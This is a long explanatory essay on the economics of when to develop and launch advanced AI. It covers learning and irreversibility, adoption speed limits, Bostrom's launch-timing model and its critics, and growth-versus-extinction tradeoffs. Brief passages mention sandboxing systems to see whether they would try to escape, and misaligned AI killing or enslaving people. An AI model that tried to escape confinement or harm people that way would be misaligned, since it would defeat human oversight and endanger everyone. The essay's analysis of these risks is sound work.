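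The effect of better information on saving is less straightforward. Spending is irreversible, because the money is gone. Better information about investments gives a person a reason to save more, because she can use her savings better. But it also leads her to expect to be better off later, so she can afford to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses value to her as she grows richer. Better information makes her save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

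Expecting to learn more later can have only a small effect on how much a person saves now. Suppose she has 100 units to spend over three periods that matter to her equally. Savings earn nothing between the first and second periods, but between the second and third they either quadruple or lose three quarters of their value, with equal odds. If her risk aversion is 2, she saves 71.1 units in the first period when she expects no information, and 70.3 when she expects to learn the return before her second decision. If her risk aversion is 0.5, expecting that information raises her savings from 71.9 to 73.8.

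Epstein's general test depends on how the benefit of going slightly further today varies with what people will believe tomorrow. If that benefit is a concave function of their later beliefs, better information favours going less far now, and if it is convex, going further. If it is neither, the answer depends on the details of the information.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply the test to a substance that accumulates and may turn out to be toxic. Society has a reason not to cut back yet, because future research will let it adjust its consumption once it knows the danger. But it also has a reason to cut back early, because it will use more of the substance whenever the research looks reassuring, and so take on more risk. They find that better research justifies an earlier cut only if prudence, or how strongly people want to save against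 an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For people with constant relative risk aversion, this means that their relative risk aversion must be below 1, as in Epstein's savings example.

Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the conditions others had treated as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They think the remaining exceptions probably matter little in practice. A later version of their work, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, still finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another. Real people could easily be that reluctant, so the exceptions seem hard to dismiss.

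The simple result applies to a single launch, where the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. The exceptions matter for governments that decide each year how much AI to use. If they expect much better monitoring in five years, they might reasonably accept more AI today because they will be better able to limit the damage later.

### Does AI reveal its dangers with time or through use?

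Two economic models of AI give nearly opposite advice, and most of the difference comes from how they assume people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. A risk-neutral planner starts with an estimate of the probability of a disaster and lowers it every year that passes without one.

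In their numerical example, that probability starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back. The planner's estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 percent.

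When the potential damage is large, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Faster improvement also makes a disaster more harmful, and when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a short delay loses little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement leads to faster adoption.

Most of this depends on the assumption that how widely people use the technology does not affect the rate at which the disaster arrives or the planner learns about it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification and say that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. For the first critical try, their assumption may give too much weight to years without a catastrophe. Twenty such years are much less reassuring if no system was yet strong enough to cause a catastrophe than if one could have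 happened at any time.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods, and a regulator chooses how widely people use AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period rises in proportion to use, from zero with no use to one with full use. When adoption is reversible, this favours using AI sooner. Even a regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good at first may want to adopt it fully, because they can withdraw it if the harm appears.

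The next table applies his model to invented numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 100 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 300. The regulator values the second period at 90 percent of the first.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if nobody can learn | If use teaches and adoption is reversible | If use teaches and adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% of full use |
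| 35% | None | Full | 46% of full use |
| 40% | None | Full | None |

At 30 percent, an optimistic regulator holds back because the step is irreversible. At 35 percent, a pessimistic regulator tries some AI for the chance to learn, even though nobody can withdraw it. At 40 percent, the information is no longer worth the permanent damage. Economic Policy's summary of *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* therefore overstates the conclusion in saying that learning through use turns the precautionary argument "on its head", which is true in the reversible case but only sometimes in the irreversible one.

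Gans finds that when people can instead discover the harm in a laboratory, learning never speeds up adoption, and it delays adoption if that adoption is irreversible and the regulator is optimistic. This result is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well when a product behaves in use as it did in tests, as drugs often do. It works less well for AI that changes how people behave. For example, a test could show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not how students will study once they all have one.

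Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general kind of AI. He also assumes in his model that the regulator still exists in the second period to use what it has learned, which would not be true after an extinction. His argument for learning through use is therefore strong for ordinary harms but weak for the failures that motivate a delay. The two cases can be hard to separate in practice, since people may need to use an AI system widely to learn how it affects schools, but confine the same system carefully to learn whether it would try to escape.

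A regulator could combine the approaches. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that the regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting, and then use the results to release or withdraw it. The paper finds that taxing the expected harm alone doesn't achieve the best outcome, partly because the regulator can't see how dangerous the developers think their algorithm is. A sandbox is most useful against catastrophe if it is realistic enough to reveal the danger but secure enough to contain it.

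### A speed limit for companies that know more than regulators

A company may have good information and still not wait long enough. Suppose the company in the original example bears only a tenth of the damage from a bad system. Deploying at once is then worth 95 − 5, or 90 units, to it, while waiting is still worth 85.5. It would deploy immediately, although society would be far better off if it waited. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms which bear only part of the damage adopt a new technology too fast.

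The regulator might know less than the company about both the technology and the company's motives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works well anyway. In their model, scaling up the technology is irreversible. The company learns both by scaling up and as time passes, and the two kinds of learning can depend on each other, for example when a side effect becomes visible only after enough use and enough time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to take risks, because it may gain more than its share if things go well or lose less if they go badly.

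They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes that path the company's maximum. The regulator changes the limit as it learns more. A pause is a special case in which the limit stays where it is for a while.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, across everything the company might know and every degree of risk-taking in their model. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than follow its own best plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan is worth. Under the speed limit, a company that likes risk will go more slowly than the limit only if it has learned something discouraging or expects to learn something valuable by waiting. Society is more cautious than the company,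 so it also gains when the company slows down. The outcome is therefore never worse than the regulator's own plan.

A regulator may not keep its word, because a rule that looks good today may look bad once the technology has grown or the regulator has ruled out some of the dangers it was guarding against. If companies expect the regulator to give in, they may change their behaviour to influence the next rule. A second result is that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one.

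These results rely mainly on the assumption that companies tend to take too much risk. A company more cautious than society might go too slowly, and a speed limit couldn't make it go faster. The assumption looks reasonable for firms racing to build superintelligence. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure and enforce the limit. The theorems don't determine how tight the limit should be. A regulator who thinks scaling is the only way to learn would set a looser limit than one who expects to learn a great deal by waiting. The model can also include time for safety research, by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate that may be slower at larger scales.

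Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that the time for a limit has come. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. Developers learned about that danger by running more capable systems, which is consistent with the argument for learning through use. But the attack would also give a regulator with an adaptive limit a reason to consider tightening it.

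## What does delay cost people alive today, and how long a wait is worth it to them?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. If an aligned superintelligence could cure both, many people would die during a delay who could have been saved. In the running example, a year of waiting loses 1 unit out of 100, but that figure is invented. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tries to derive the loss from death rates, counting only the interests of people alive now. The numbers are new, but the idea that these people should want speed goes back at least to his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of that book, people alive today are at risk of dying within a century, and advanced technology might save them.

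### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of rapid AI development compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks decades of life for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of heart failure that adds up over time (a state risk). The operation might kill him at once (a transition risk), but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health.

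The patient could also wait, perhaps because a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Whether he should wait depends on how fast his heart is getting worse, how much better the new surgeon is, and how much he would enjoy the extra years. Bostrom applies the same considerations to superintelligence in his models.

The comparison with surgery fits the risks better than the decision. A patient decides whether to risk his own life, but launching advanced AI would impose the risk on about 8.2 billion people, including many who would have refused.

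### Launching now or never

The simplest model allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

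A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when 1 − x is greater than 40/1,400, which means x is below about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because success would give people 35 times as many years as they would otherwise have left. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, launching would be better only if the risk of failure were below 33 percent. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year now, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

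In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97 percent risk acceptable could be highly misleading, because the model only shows when launching raises average life expectancy. The model also leaves out the option of launching later. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier concluded, more modestly, that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

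### How long to wait

The timing model adds safety research. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and m₁ is 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe is p₀ today and falls at a continuous rate r. A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an r of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

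E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If today's risk is already below p*, the best plan is to launch at once. Otherwise it is to wait until the risk has fallen that far, which takes

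t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

In the running example, p* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent falls to that level in about 0.7 years, and one that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.4 years. The risk at launch is the same in both cases because, once it has fallen to 19 percent, the people still alive face the same choice however high it started.

The wait in the 20 percent case is short because the gain and loss from waiting are almost equal. A year of research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, so waiting loses about 2 units out of 100. The best wait was seven years when the loss was only 1 unit.

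The next table gives the results of the formula for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

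Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait and get almost no safety in return. When it is very fast, it pays to hold out for a much lower risk, but research reaches that level within a year or two. The longest waits come in between, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years to do its work. (Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently a slip that a commenter caught.)

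The exact dates tend to get more attention than they deserve. In the 20 percent case, an immediate launch gives an expected 1,120 more years of life, and the best possible wait adds less than one year. Waiting much longer than eight months also reduces life expectancy by a fairly small proportion. The same commenter calculated that someone willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent.

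### How many people die during the wait

A death rate of 2.5 percent doesn't match the figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.75 percent of a population of 8.2 billion. At 2.5 percent, about 205 million people would die each year, more than three times the actual number.

Bostrom doesn't try the lower rate in his formula. Setting m₀ to 0.75 percent and changing nothing else lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19 percent to 6 percent. The best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years in the 20 percent case, and from 9.4 years to about 20 years in the 50 percent case.

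Counting expected deaths shows why the change is so large. Launching today at a 20 percent risk would kill an expected 1.64 billion people. If the world waits a year, 62 million people die in the meantime, and an 18 percent risk to the rest adds an expected 1.46 billion deaths. That total is about 110 million lower than if the launch happened today. If 205 million people died during the year instead, the two options would lead to almost the same number of expected deaths.

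Neither constant rate fits the people alive today. A constant 0.75 percent would give them another 133 years on average, which is absurd. The world's death rate is low because so many people are young, and the rate among today's population will rise as they age. A constant 2.5 percent gives the correct average of 40 years, but it puts far too many deaths in the next few years, and those deaths matter most when choosing between launching now and launching soon.

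A better approximation is a death rate that starts at 0.75 percent and rises by 3.7 percent of itself each year, which also gives an average of about 40 more years of life. The best wait is then about eight and a half years if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 15 years if it starts at 50 percent. The risk at launch is roughly 8 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. These figures are also not Bostrom's, and a more accurate estimate would use life tables for every country. But they suggest that his method supports a considerably longer delay than his own numbers do.

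Over a delay of eight and a half years, about 7 percent of people alive today, or nearly 600 million, would die. The wait is worthwhile in the model only because research removes a tenth of the risk every year. If research removed only a hundredth, launching immediately at a 20 percent risk would still be best, even with the lower death rate.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life has counted the same no matter when it comes or how good it is. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The next table adds each change to the ones above it, keeping the 2.5 percent death rate he uses and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk.

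| Assumptions | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years can lengthen the best wait. Most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, so a 3 percent discount rate greatly reduces their present value, while the risk of dying in a failed launch is still near. Discounting can shorten the wait when life after the launch is much better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. In the 50 percent case with life twice as good, the best wait is about 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

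The better life would be after a successful launch, the less time it is worth waiting, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate, launching is never worthwhile while the risk is above about 34 percent, however good the future would be. When the benefit is enormous, the chance of getting it matters most, and waiting can still improve that chance.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, although their expected number of years is the same either way. Bostrom models this by valuing each additional year somewhat less than the one before. He takes the strength of the effect from health economics studies in which people choose between lives of different length and quality. The effect changes his answers only moderately, but those studies concern ordinary lifespans, and a choice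 between 40 years and 1,400 is far outside that range.

### Old and young

People of different ages should want different launch dates. At 20, a healthy person in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. The numerator of p* is therefore zero for her, so no risk of catastrophe is worth taking yet if research is still lowering that risk. She can wait until ageing becomes the greater danger to her.

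In rich countries the adult death rate roughly doubles every ten years, starting from about 0.07 percent at age 20. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a rough calculation suggests that a 20-year-old who cares only about the length of her own life should want to wait about 21 years. With the same priorities, a 40-year-old should want to wait about 12 years, a 60-year-old between four and five, and an 80-year-old should not want to wait at all.

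Illness and poverty, like old age, make a long wait less worthwhile. Someone with a painful disease has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a safer one. Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor tend to gain most from launching early. But the result depends on who counts as badly off. If the badly off are those with the fewest years left, the elderly get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If a life is more or less complete at seventy, the young have the stronger claim and the launch should come significantly later.

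Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at seventy. He thinks people find it plausible because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whom to favour. On most views, a ten-year-old killed by a failed launch is far worse off than an 80-year-old who dies of old age because the world waited.

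People also care about each other, so a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

One launch date has to serve everyone, and the population keeps changing. If a government repeats the calculation every year for whoever is then alive, births keep the average death rate low, and the best wait in the 20 percent case goes back up from eight and a half years to about 11. Bostrom mentions a worse possibility, that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group could find its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

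### What if superintelligence doesn't end ageing?

The 1,400 years are an assumption, and Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the figure somewhat arbitrarily. Even if success meant living for a billion years, the best wait in the 20 percent case would only fall from eight months to about five. A much smaller figure has a larger effect. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best wait would be almost 11 years.

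Doubt about whether the treatments will work matters less than one might expect. If a successful launch has only a one in ten chance of ending ageing, and people otherwise live as long as they do now, life expectancy after a successful launch is still 176 years. The best wait is then a little under three years.

The treatments might also come slowly. New drugs have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people, which is why Bostrom doubts that AI slightly weaker than superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths. The same could be true of a superintelligence's discoveries, since even a superintelligence would need ten years to run a trial that follows patients for ten years. In the formula, a ten-year lag raises the best wait only from eight months to nine, because it postpones the benefits by the same amount whenever the launch happens.

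A more serious problem is that the treatments may not reach everyone. Several commenters asked what would happen if rich people or rich countries kept them for themselves. If the treatments were certain to work but reached only one person in ten, the average would again be 176 years and the formula would again recommend waiting just under three years. But the other nine would face the danger of the launch without gaining any years of life. If they care only about length of life, they should oppose a launch at any level of risk, and the average doesn't show this conflict.

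Better medicine may also save the same lives without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk is very low, because most people alive today would still be alive then. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter considered a glaring omission. A small chance wouldn't change much, but a good chance of one within twenty or thirty years would be a strong reason for younger people to wait.

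The model of failure is also simple, because Bostrom's probabilities refer only to extinction. He could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment if some misaligned AIs would leave people alive. Other commenters pointed out that survivors could end up in permanent servitude or worse. If failure can be worse than death, counting it as zero remaining years makes an early launch look better than it is.

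### Who gets to accept the risk?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that an aligned superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for extending life, but he finds the support for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. One of his complaints is that Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström thinks ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't agree even to 1 percent.

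He gives no survey evidence, but he is probably right about many people. The go/no-go model can't easily explain their choice. Under the model, anyone who refuses a 1 percent risk of immediate death in exchange for living 1,400 years instead of 40 must value the longer life at most about 1 percent more than the shorter one. Some people may feel that way, but it seems more likely that most of them also care about things the model leaves out, such as whether their children grow up or whether the world goes on without them.

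When the paper appeared, the researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery comparison gives the patient's preferences no role and leaves the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that patients normally make the final decision, and that somebody can still analyse the options to help them choose. He accepted that people want their children to be happy, but said they want the same for their parents. He thinks a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis that aims to minimise the risk of extinction.

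That reply works for a single patient but doesn't explain how billions of people could agree to the same operation. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. Bostrom thinks the decision will probably come from processes that are not very legitimate, and asks how people could nudge them in a better direction. This may be realistic, but it doesn't answer Häggström's moral objection. A vote wouldn't fully answer it either, because a majority could still impose a fatal risk on a minority that rejects it.

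Another commenter illustrated the problem differently. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. The go/no-go model would then approve a plan that was certain to kill 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. The commenter argues that a 97 percent chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the plan leaves survivors who can have children.

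Bostrom replies that the model was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that the plan, unlike a shared gamble, produces a very unequal result. These distinctions are reasonable, but they also count against relying on the model. If it matters how people die and how equal the outcome is, a rise in average life expectancy can't by itself justify a launch. Even at a lower risk of 19 percent, the basic timing model gives launching the same value as killing more than 1.5 billion people to give everyone else 1,400 years.

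Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could do harm. But he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if nobody but existing people counts. In the PDF of his paper, he writes that it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls this only "plausible". "Plausible" is the right word, because so much depends on the death rate and the speed of safety research.

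Some people would defend counting only the near future on practical grounds. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that people can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so they should be very reluctant to impose huge, concrete harms on the living for speculative benefits later. This is a good reason to take the 62 million deaths a year seriously, but a weaker reason to hurry, because a failed launch would also kill people in the short term and the promise of 1,400 years is highly speculative too.

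Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more complicated view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament". He had planned to analyse the best launch date from the impersonal view as well, but dropped that part because the paper was already long, and says he may never write it.

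## How does the answer change if future generations count?

If future generations count, a much longer wait can be worthwhile, unless waiting is dangerous. Bostrom sketched the central argument of this impersonal analysis in 2003, and other researchers have since modelled much of the rest.

### Astronomical waste

Stars are burning fuel that a spacefaring civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom called this astronomical waste, and in 2003 he estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could support 10^10 people. A century's delay would then mean 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

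Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed, although these figures seem to call for as much speed as possible, because a delay would lose far less of the future than extinction would. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasted one billion years and every year were equally good, a 1 percent chance of losing it would be as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the running example, the first year of safety research lowers the risk at launch by two percentage points, which on these figures would justify waiting 20 million years.

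The argument assumes that value adds up across people, so it is a loss if a happy person never comes to exist. It also assumes that a good year in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that success would lead to a very long future full of lives worth living. Bostrom notes that some of these assumptions can be relaxed. With so many possible future people, even a moral view that gives each additional person less weight than the last can lead to the same conclusion.

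But humanity could not safely wait 10 million years. A war or an engineered pandemic might cause human extinction during the wait, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented it. On the impersonal view, this risk is the main drawback of delay.

### Binder's rule

Binder's 2021 model weighs that danger against the risk of the launch. The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good long-term future, so lost time doesn't matter in itself. Until the launch, other causes of extinction carry a constant hazard rate m. A failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one ends all danger for good. If the risk at launch is p₀ today and falls at a rate r, the chance of a good future after waiting t years is

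P(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. Let p be the risk that remains at some point during the wait. Waiting slightly longer gains safety at the rate r × p. It also loses m × (1 − p), because another danger may strike first and a launch might have prevented it. The two are equal when the remaining risk has fallen to

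p* = m/(m + r).

This is the person-affecting formula applied to humanity instead of an individual. Here the background risk replaces a person's death rate, and humanity never goes extinct if it survives the launch.

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, humanity should launch when the launch risk falls to about 0.9 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with 0.7 years in Bostrom's basic person-affecting model. From 50 percent, it takes about 38 years.

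| Years before launch | Risk at launch | Chance that another danger strikes first | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 96.2% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 95.8% |

Three quarters of the gain from waiting comes in the first ten years. After twenty years, the exact date hardly matters, and waiting eleven years too long loses less than half a percentage point.

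Slow research changes the comparison between the two moral views even more. If the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes only a hundredth of it each year, launching at once is best under the person-affecting model, while Binder's rule calls for waiting 79 years. The wait raises the chance of a good future only from 80 to 84 percent. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would accept that trade, even though most people alive today wouldn't live to see the result.

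A government might accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. If it sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction in a nuclear war, under the same rule it would launch once the risk falls to 8.7 percent. Binder therefore warns that sharing a safety technique could do harm. If a new technique cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait another 20 years. But without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later, when the risk reached 8.7 percent. So sharing does harm only if somebody would have used those three years to restrain the government.

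### How dangerous is the wait?

The length of the best wait depends heavily on the background risk. The next table keeps the yearly fall of one tenth.

| Background risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
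| 3% | 22% | None | 8 years |

From a starting risk of 20 percent, any background risk above about 2.6 percent a year makes it best to launch at once.

Natural disasters add almost nothing to the risk of waiting. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than one chance in 870,000 of ending humanity in a given year. If those were the only dangers, the best wait would be about 93 years. Asteroid risk alone would therefore favor a long wait, although Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested that the alternative to making AGI go well is to wait for the asteroid, according to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*.

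Dangers that people create are much harder to estimate. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. The writer Scott Alexander, however, puts the chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in steep decline within a century at over 50 percent. If all of that were extinction, the risk would be about 0.7 percent a year, and the best wait from 20 percent would be 11 years. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues against such forecasts, noting that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years and that those years were not catastrophic.

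The history of one industry is weak evidence about extinction, and Alexander's figure combines extinction with decline, which people might recover from. The plausible range is still about 10 to 50 years. The background risk could also change, because AI models already in use could help people cause a pandemic or stop one.

Binder also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove every other danger. If it only halved a background risk of 0.1 percent, a launch would offer less protection, and the best wait from 20 percent would rise to about 36 years.

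### What riches are worth

Binder's model leaves out the prosperity that most economists would expect from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for rapid growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to use AI, then keeps the level of consumption it has reached.

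As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times a year's consumption. Society should stop using AI once this multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten here.

How soon society should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Society should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative extinction risk has reached 33 percent. If relative risk aversion is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the cumulative risk is 4 percent.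 If AI carries a 2 percent extinction risk a year, it isn't worth using at all, even with log utility.

Jones's second model treats the danger as a single risk at launch and compares launching with never launching. The next table gives the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

| How fast money loses value | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
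|---|---|---|
| Close to log utility | 35% | 57% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent. Medicine makes far more difference because it adds years of life, which is also what extinction takes away, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does.

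Counting future generations makes Jones's planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but less cautious if AI also lengthens lives. With very little discounting of the future and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, so the population doubles. A utilitarian who counts all of them equally would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange.

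The 91 percent figure has little bearing on delay because it comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever, as Bostrom's 97 percent did. If society launches in 30 years instead, almost all future generations still get the longer lives, and they face a much smaller chance of never existing. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and apply his calculation then.

### Buying safety with money

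Society can also spend more on safety while it waits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income to limit COVID, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people.

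In Jones's baseline, AI poses a 1 percent extinction risk ten years from now. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of its income on safety in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of income. In a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is tiny or the spending does little good.

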